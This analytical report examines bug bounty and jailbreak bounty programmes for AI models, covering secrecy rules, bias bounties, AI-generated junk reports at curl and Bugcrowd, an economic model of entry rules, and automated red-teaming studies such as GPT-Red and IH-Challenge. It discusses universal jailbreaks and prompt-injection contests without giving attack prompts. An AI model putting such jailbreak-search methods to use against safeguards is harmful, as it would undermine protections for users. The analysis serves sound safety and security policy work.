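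Selecting participants can raise the share who succeed but narrow the range of methods tested. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 20 of them could find a universal jailbreak. If the company admits 200 people, including ten of the 20, the share of participants who could succeed rises from 2% to 5%. But the company has turned away the other ten, and any methods that only they would have tried go untested.

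The forum post proposes a lower bar for entry that would still keep out most spam. People with no track record could prove their skill in a test environment with nothing sensitive in it, and explain how they chose their attacks. For example, a company could ask applicants to get dessert recipes out of the cookery assistant. This would be fairer to talented beginners than judging them on past work, although success on such a test might not carry over to a model with much stronger safeguards.

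A challenge can be open to the public even when its subject is dangerous, as Anthropic's challenge on chemical weapons was. Anthropic could run a similar one from time to time and invite the best entrants into its gated programme.

People who aren't admitted to a bounty can sometimes still report what they find, but without a promise of payment. In May 2025 Anthropic opened a form for reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. The forum post includes Anthropic's offer to reply within seven days if a jailbreak worked, but no mention of a reward. The form may bring in some jailbreaks that Anthropic would otherwise miss, mostly from people who would have searched for them anyway.

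### What do secrecy agreements prevent?

Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they are in it. They need permission to disclose jailbreaks (even ones Anthropic has fixed), the test questions, details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish the data they submit. In OpenAI's biology programme, a non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

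There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret. In biology, a published method could help someone do serious harm before the company can respond. Publishing a jailbreak can be dangerous even after the company has fixed it, because a small variation may get past the fix or the same method may work on another company's model. The test questions are also much less useful if people can prepare for them.

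But if a method might work on other companies' models, that is also a reason to share it. Attacks that worked on the most robust model in Gray Swan's contest often worked on the others too. A participant who finds a similar attack in Anthropic's programme can't warn OpenAI or Google unless Anthropic agrees. Anthropic could warn them itself, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

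Secrecy also makes people less likely to copy each other, but newcomers can't learn from earlier reports, and two people can spend weeks on the same idea.

Outsiders also can't check the company's decisions. If Anthropic rejects a jailbreak because the answers weren't detailed enough, the participant can't show the answers to an independent biologist for a second opinion. The forum post's author wants companies to publish accepted and rejected reports with explanations, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. This would show participants what is worth their time, and companies that judged reports fairly would get credit for it.

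Under its ordinary security rules, OpenAI aims to let researchers publish within 90 days. A fixed deadline works less well for jailbreaks, because a developer may still be unsure after 90 days whether it has fixed the problem.

A company could keep jailbreak prompts and answers secret but report how many people searched and for how long, and how many reports it rejected and why. The case for keeping dangerous prompts secret is strong, but it doesn't justify hiding these basic figures. Feffer and colleagues also chose partial disclosure. They don't plan to publish their full collection of attacks, but will provide it on request to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers.

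### Bounties for bias

Some organisations have run bounties for finding unfair treatment of particular groups, under quite different rules. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) identified five such programmes from 2021 to 2024, all run by American organisations as contests with a closing date. Four were open to the public. The fifth was a Bugcrowd service that offered companies a private group of trusted security researchers.

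Twitter held the first contest in 2021, after users complained that its image-cropping tool was racially biased. It gave contestants the tool's model and code, whereas people in the jailbreak programmes usually see only the finished product. Contestants had a week to submit evidence of a harm, code to reproduce it and an explanation of why it mattered. The prizes totalled $7,000, and contestants could publish their findings after a set time without asking Twitter.

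Four judges gave each entry points for the type of harm, then adjusted the score for factors such as how severe the harm was, how many people it affected and how convincingly the entrant had demonstrated it. The judges therefore had to decide how much a harm mattered as well as whether it was real. A universal jailbreak bounty requires less of this judgment, because the company decides which answers would be dangerous before anyone starts.

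The Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful AI, criticised Twitter for giving more points to harms that affected more people. This gave entrants less reason to look for harms to small groups, such as transgender people. The system in one of the surveyed research papers has a related difficulty. Participants identify a group for which a model makes too many errors and submit a better model for that group. The organiser can base the reward on the group's size and how much the new model improves results for it.

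Suppose the reward is proportional to the drop in a group's error rate multiplied by the group's share of users. Someone who cuts the error rate from 30% to 10% for a group that makes up 2% of users would earn the same as someone who cuts it from 10% to 9% for 40% of users, because 2% × 20 = 40% × 1. This is sensible if the aim is to reduce the total number of errors, but it is a poor way to find the people the model treats worst.

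Organisers also tried to attract people who weren't programmers. In 2024, the US Department of Defense ran a contest in which members of the American public looked for bias through an ordinary chat window. It offered $24,000 in prizes, including $250 for everyone who got through the qualifying stage. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, held contests at several levels of difficulty. At the beginners' level of its first contest, staff judged how many harmful answers people's prompts produced and how varied the prompts were, so repeating one successful trick was less rewarding.

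Although entry was open, Kucenko and colleagues found that most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. The Defense Department's contest required no coding, but a security professional won it. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, so finding a harm doesn't always require having experienced it. Without a list of everyone who entered, it is hard to tell whether people with less technical backgrounds stayed away or entered and lost.

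Taking part can also be harder on the people a bias affects. Kucenko and colleagues describe a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties, where participants worried about having to see harmful content and about being outed. The workshop's organisers wanted affected communities to own the bounties, partly because a company has a conflict of interest when it judges complaints about itself. Community ownership might attract people who distrust the company, but a community group would still need the company's cooperation to fix a problem.

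### What would a common reporting channel add?

Someone who finds a failure outside every programme's rules still has to decide whom to tell. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts any kind of AI flaw, from a biased answer to a security hole. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the system stops the normal report and shows which authorities to contact. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next.

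The reporter can then choose which developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents to send the report to. The system suggests recipients based on which models the flaw affects, and the report is in a format that their software can read. If a flaw affects five companies' models and each company's form takes 30 minutes, replacing them with a single 40-minute form would save nearly two hours.

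Shared databases of reported flaws would help most with failures that affect many companies, since each company might otherwise assume the problem was someone else's. They could also reveal patterns that no single developer would notice, such as a weakness that one company's bounty participants reported only once but that is common in other models.

A common channel also has risks. Attackers would want a collection of unfixed flaws, so FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports itself. But the recipients do, and each additional recipient could leak them. Large companies can also connect their systems to the channel more easily than small ones.

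FLARE-AI doesn't require companies to pay for reports, so a searcher who hopes for a bounty still has to follow the company's rules, and sending the report to other companies could break them. Participants in Anthropic's gated programme would need the company's permission to use FLARE-AI to warn other developers about a jailbreak found in the programme. To get the full benefit of a common channel, companies would have to change their secrecy agreements to let searchers report privately to every affected developer.

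## What happens when AI tools lower the cost of searching and reporting?

AI tools can save searchers far more time than a shorter form can, because they can both look for faults and write the reports. Finding real faults takes less effort, so searching becomes worthwhile for more people. Producing a convincing report that describes no real fault takes even less effort, because the sender doesn't have to find anything first.

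Suppose an AI tool writes a report for ten cents, and one report in 200 earns a $500 reward. Someone who sends 1,000 reports spends $100 and earns $2,500 on average. If each report takes 20 minutes to check, the company's staff spend about 333 hours to get five finds. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* describes the cause as "generation got cheap, but validation didn't".

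### How curl's bounty ended

The clearest record of both effects comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in most phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that curl's bug bounty would end on 31 January 2026, after almost seven years. It had paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries, according to AISLE, a company whose AI system searches for vulnerabilities.

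The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen below 5% before its bug bounty closed, according to *Copilot or Culprit* (2026), a study of AI in open-source bug reporting. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) reports that curl received seven submissions within 16 hours in January 2026, bringing the year's total to 20. Some of the seven described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

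Stenberg had already tried milder measures. According to LWN, he added a form asking people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he accepted that removing the reward would also put off some highly skilled researchers. He doubted it would end the flood of bad reports, because many of the senders sincerely believed they were helping.

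The empty reports mostly stopped, but in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg says reports overall were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, and curl was confirming 15–16% as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. If curl had been receiving 100 reports in a given period and confirming 5%, it would now receive 200 and confirm about 30. Staff would find six times as many vulnerabilities, but they would also have to check about 170 reports that aren't confirmed, up from 95.

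Ending curl's bounty probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement, because maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg, in what he calls an unscientific poll, that they saw the same trend. Better AI tools would explain why it appeared across projects.

Real reports take a lot of work too, since someone has to write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared and publish a warning. Curl was receiving about ten reports a day during one busy stretch, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Many involved combinations of settings that nobody was likely to use. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that people should now report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where more volunteers could help. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. Curl had stopped paying for reports nine months earlier, so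 a company can't count on removing the reward to stop an overload of valid reports.

### What have automated searchers found?

AISLE says that curl credited its system with 24 code changes and five published vulnerabilities in the months before the bounty closed. This is the company's own count, and it would need to be set against the number of reports curl rejected to give a success rate. For three later searches of curl, Stenberg gives both numbers:

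| Search in 2026 | Issues reported | Vulnerabilities curl confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, May | 5 | 1 |
| A security engineer working with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The Mythos figures come from *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and count only what the model labelled as confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026 describes the engineer's 22 issues. They varied in severity, and curl may have confirmed more of them later.

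*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the November search in the most detail. OSS-Scanner is a free service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source software. Of its 45 claims, five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the weakness it described. So 41 of the claims (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure.

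A bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities would have rejected 40 of the 45 reports, although most of them helped improve the program. Stenberg found the reports accurate but far too long, and said the curl project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

These counts don't allow a fair ranking of the tools. Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, so Mythos had fewer easy bugs left to find. The three searches show that automated searchers can find real faults in well-tested software. But they took place outside any bounty, and we don't know what each one cost, so we can't work out how many faults they found per dollar.

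AI tools can also write a reproducer, a short program that demonstrates the bug. *Copilot or Culprit* found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers and 5.14% of others. A reproducer is useful evidence, but staff still have to check it.

### Why did Bugcrowd's queue grow?

In March 2026 Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions more than quadrupled, but a queue can grow much faster than the number of reports coming in. Suppose 1,000 reports are waiting, 300 more arrive each day and staff clear 300 a day. If arrivals rise by 53%, to 459 a day, the queue reaches about 4,340 after three weeks, an increase of 334%. Bugcrowd also says its figure excludes legitimate reports from traditional hacking, so it may not describe the whole queue.

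In any case, the change was large, and Bugcrowd attributes it mainly to low-quality reports. It identified three sources:

- Security firms seemed to be sending reports from several accounts to train their AI systems on Bugcrowd's decisions.
- Newer researchers were using AI agents without checking what the agents had found.
- Automated systems were sending reports in bulk, often with only small differences between them.

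The firms training AI systems are the hardest to deter with money because they benefit even if they never earn a reward. Their systems learn from rejected reports. Lowering the bounty would discourage honest searchers more than it would discourage these firms.

The second group may be used to getting immediate feedback. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 chat messages between competitors and an AI assistant. Less expert users often resorted to "answer shopping", prompting the assistant repeatedly in the hope of a correct answer. A computer can reject wrong answers automatically in such a competition, but somebody has to read them in a bounty programme.

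Most bug bounty reports earned nothing even before AI tools increased their number. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says the security company has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions since December 2017, or about 19%. But bad reports used to be easier to recognise. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes convincing reports with fabricated evidence, which maintainers can spend hours disproving. Some reports may also present a bug that has already been fixed as a new discovery. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that many fixes never appear in public records, so there may be nothing to show that the report is a repeat.

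### Which rules burden whom?

Oyama and colleagues list the rules that platforms and individual programmes have introduced. Some affect only newcomers, while others make taking part harder for everyone:

| Rule | Example | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| A working proof of each fault | GitHub | Both newcomers and experts |
| A deposit with each report | Cantina | Both, especially people with little money |
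| A cap on reports | Immunefi allows one a day until a newcomer's first paid report | Newcomers |
| A cap based on past accuracy | Code4rena | Mostly newcomers and people with poor records |
| No payment below a minimum number and share of valid reports | Sherlock | Both, but newcomers more |
| A minimum reputation score to report at all | Node.js | Newcomers, whom it shuts out |
| An identity check | Bugcrowd | Both |
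| A ban or suspension | Bugcrowd | Mostly people who send many invalid reports |

Sherlock introduced its rule in July 2023, before the surge in reports, but most of the other rules date from 2025 and 2026. HackerOne and Google went further and suspended some channels for reporting vulnerabilities, according to *Copilot or Culprit*.

GitHub's *Raising the bar* welcomes AI tools but requires researchers to check the results and demonstrate real harm. GitHub now gives merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings that lead to a fix. Asking for proof works well against invented bugs, but it can also exclude real ones. Oyama and colleagues describe a case where researchers reported leaked private keys and got no bounty, because the triagers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

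A deposit can be more selective. In the earlier example, each ten-cent report earned $2.50 on average. If the sender also loses a $10 deposit whenever a report fails, the average profit of $2.40 becomes a loss of about $7.55. Cantina returns the deposit on reports it rejects if the researcher acted in good faith. With that rule, an expert whose reports staff mistake for spam 2% of the time would lose only about 20 cents per report on average. But a deposit is harder on someone who doesn't have $10 to spare or can't easily send it.

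Bugcrowd's suspensions also fall mainly on people with poor records. Bugcrowd reviews an account after ten invalid reports in a row and may suspend it for 30 days if the reports came from unchecked AI output. If 80% of a beginner's reports are invalid, the chance that the next ten are all invalid is about 11%. For an expert with 20% invalid reports, it is about one in ten million.

At first, Bugcrowd required an identity check only after ten invalid reports. It later said that everyone in its managed bounty programmes would need the check from May. This makes it harder for someone with a banned account to return under a new name, but researchers who value their privacy must now verify their identity before sending their first report.

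Bugcrowd argues against rejecting reports just because someone used AI. It can't reliably identify them, and some of the best researchers use AI too.

### When do the rules help the company?

Rules that deter empty reports can also deter people who would have found something. Oyama and colleagues studied this trade-off by extending the race between experts and attackers in the model of Gal-Or and colleagues. They added an entry burden for experts, which stands for the platform's rules, and the company's cost of triage. The model works in three steps:

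- The company announces a bounty.
- Experts join until the expected pay, after subtracting the cost of their search effort, equals the entry burden.
- Experts and attackers choose how hard to search. Attackers don't use the platform, so they carry no entry burden.

The company's total cost is:

C = K × (m × P_b × T + n × P_e × p) + β × n × α

Here K is the probability that a severe bug remains, m and n are the numbers of attackers and experts, and P_b and P_e are the chances that a given attacker or expert finds it first. T is the damage from an attack, p is the bounty and α is each expert's effort. The triage burden, β, is the cost of handling the reports that one unit of effort produces.

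In the base case, an expert's pay after effort costs equals α², so α is the square root of the entry burden. This is why the experts who remain work harder when the burden rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750. But their number falls from 25.81 to 8.79, and total effort from 9.25 to 3.68. The success rates that Oyama and colleagues report imply these costs for a triage burden of 0.20:

| Cost to the company | Before the rule | After the rule |
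|---|---|---|
| Damage by attackers | 8.64 | 12.21 |
| Bounties | 4.46 | 2.07 |
| Triage | 1.85 | 0.74 |
| Total | 14.95 | 15.01 |

The company spends less on bounties and triage, but attackers win more races, and the extra damage slightly outweighs the savings. The total rises by 0.062. If triage were free, it would rise by 1.177. More generally, the change in cost is:

ΔC = 1.177 − 5.575β

The rule helps the company when β is above about 0.211 and hurts it when β is lower. The unit of β exists only in the model, but at this threshold triage makes up about 13% of the company's total cost before the rule, which is easier to compare with a real programme. The threshold is higher for a company with more to lose from an attack.

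A platform might not notice that the group as a whole finds less, because each remaining expert's chance of being first rises from 1.69% to 2.30%, which makes the average researcher look more successful.

### A company that resets its bounty

These results assume that the company keeps the same bounty after the platform introduces the rule. If it chooses the best bounty both before and after, the rule never saves it money in the base case. The rule raises the company's cost by 0.92 when triage is free. The increase falls to zero at a triage burden of about 0.302, where the best bounty no longer attracts anyone. A company that wants fewer reports can lower its bounty, so it gains nothing from a rule that makes experts more expensive to attract.

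At a triage burden of 0.20, the company raises its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67 to keep more experts, but it still keeps only 42% of them, and its total cost rises by 0.435. But Oyama and colleagues found that the rule can help when attacks do little damage and the entry burden starts so low that people join even without a bounty, because the company then can't reduce reports by cutting the reward. Curl is in a similar situation, since it now pays nothing and still receives more reports than it can comfortably handle.

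### How much should we trust the threshold?

The model's largest omission is spam. It assumes that all reports come from experts' search effort, so it leaves out the benefit of stopping empty reports. With an unchanged bounty and a triage burden of 0.20, the rule would lower the company's total cost if it also stopped spam that cost just over 0.062 to check, about 0.4% of that total. For the company that resets its bounty, the figure is 0.435, or about 3%. Many programmes probably lose more than that to spam, so the base case is not a good argument against all such rules.

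The numbers are also illustrative. In the base case, attackers win most of the races, but in reality they exploit only a few percent of disclosed vulnerabilities. When Oyama and colleagues adjusted the model so that attackers won 5% to 50% of the time, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. Attackers and bounty hunters may also look for different bugs, in which case losing some hunters helps attackers less. However, in a version where the company sets its bounty after seeing how many experts have joined, the threshold is 0.656. So the model is more useful for identifying the trade-off than for deciding whether a particular rule is worth it.

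Oyama and colleagues offer a test that a company can apply to its own records. The rule has helped if the savings on triage and bounties exceed the damage from one attack multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a company saves $200,000 and receives four fewer valid severe reports. If an attack costs $30,000, the rule helped, because the added damage can't exceed $120,000. If an attack costs $100,000, the added damage could reach $400,000, but attackers may not find all four bugs, so the test is inconclusive.

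### Does automatic checking solve the problem for AI models?

OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, which now requires every reporter to pass a CAPTCHA, so people who test AI models already face these rules. But some failures of AI models are much cheaper to check than software bugs. If a report claims that a prompt gets a model to answer five set questions, a computer can run the prompt 20 times and grade the results, which costs $2 at ten cents a run. If nearly all triage were this cheap, barriers that deter experts would make little sense, because they would save the company almost nothing.

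An automatic grader can be wrong about whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and applied eight automatic graders to the same model outputs. The choice of grader and passing score changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models appeared more robust. The experiment used only English prompts and two open models, so graders may agree more often elsewhere.

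Even a good grader can accept mostly false finds when attempts cost little. Suppose an automated searcher submits 10,000 attempts, of which ten are real jailbreaks. If the grader recognises all ten but wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, it accepts about 110 results, and only 9% of them are real. Staff have 110 results to check instead of 10,000, but they can't simply pay for everything the grader accepts. They also have to decide which successes are new and how serious they are.

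Automatic checking works best when the harmful action leaves a clear trace, such as an agent sending a test file to the wrong address. It works less well for an answer about biology that may contain subtle errors. OpenAI and Anthropic already limit entry to their biology programmes for other reasons.

### Automated attackers against people

No AI developer appears to have published separate counts for people and automated searchers in the same bounty. The closest comparison comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI took scenarios from the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. GPT-Red had a substantially higher average success rate than the people.

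This is strong evidence that automated attackers can compete with people on well-defined tasks. But the people had already finished and couldn't respond to GPT-Red's results. OpenAI also cautions that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human red teamers, and we can't tell from its higher success rate whether it found weaknesses that the people missed.

A separate test in *IH-Challenge* (2026) let people keep adjusting their attacks. It employed 127 remote workers in the United States, who each tried about ten combinations of system and task type, usually for a bounty of $510 per combination. On GPT-5-Mini, they succeeded at 36.2% of 271 tasks, after an average of about 33 attempts per task. The success rate fell to 11.7% on a version with extra training and to 7.1% when the researchers added a monitor, although people made more attempts in both cases.

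The success rate per attempt on GPT-5-Mini was 1.5%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 39% in 33 attempts, close to the actual result, and about 99% in 300. Real attempts aren't independent, and some tasks may be impossible. Few people would make 300 attempts at one task for a share of $510, but an automated searcher could do it cheaply.

Developers can use the same tools before outsiders start searching. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's engineers, in a project called Defense Factory, use the company's models to find and reproduce software vulnerabilities and test fixes. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI also plans an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers.

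If a developer's own tools remove the easy failures, outsiders are less likely to find a failure, and in the crowdsearch model the developer may have to raise the prize to compensate. Suppose these tools cut each outsider's chance from 10% to 5%. If outsiders' own AI tools also halve the cost of searching, a very large crowd is as likely to succeed as before with the same prize. If the cost falls by only a quarter, the developer has to raise the prize by 50% to keep the crowd's chance the same.
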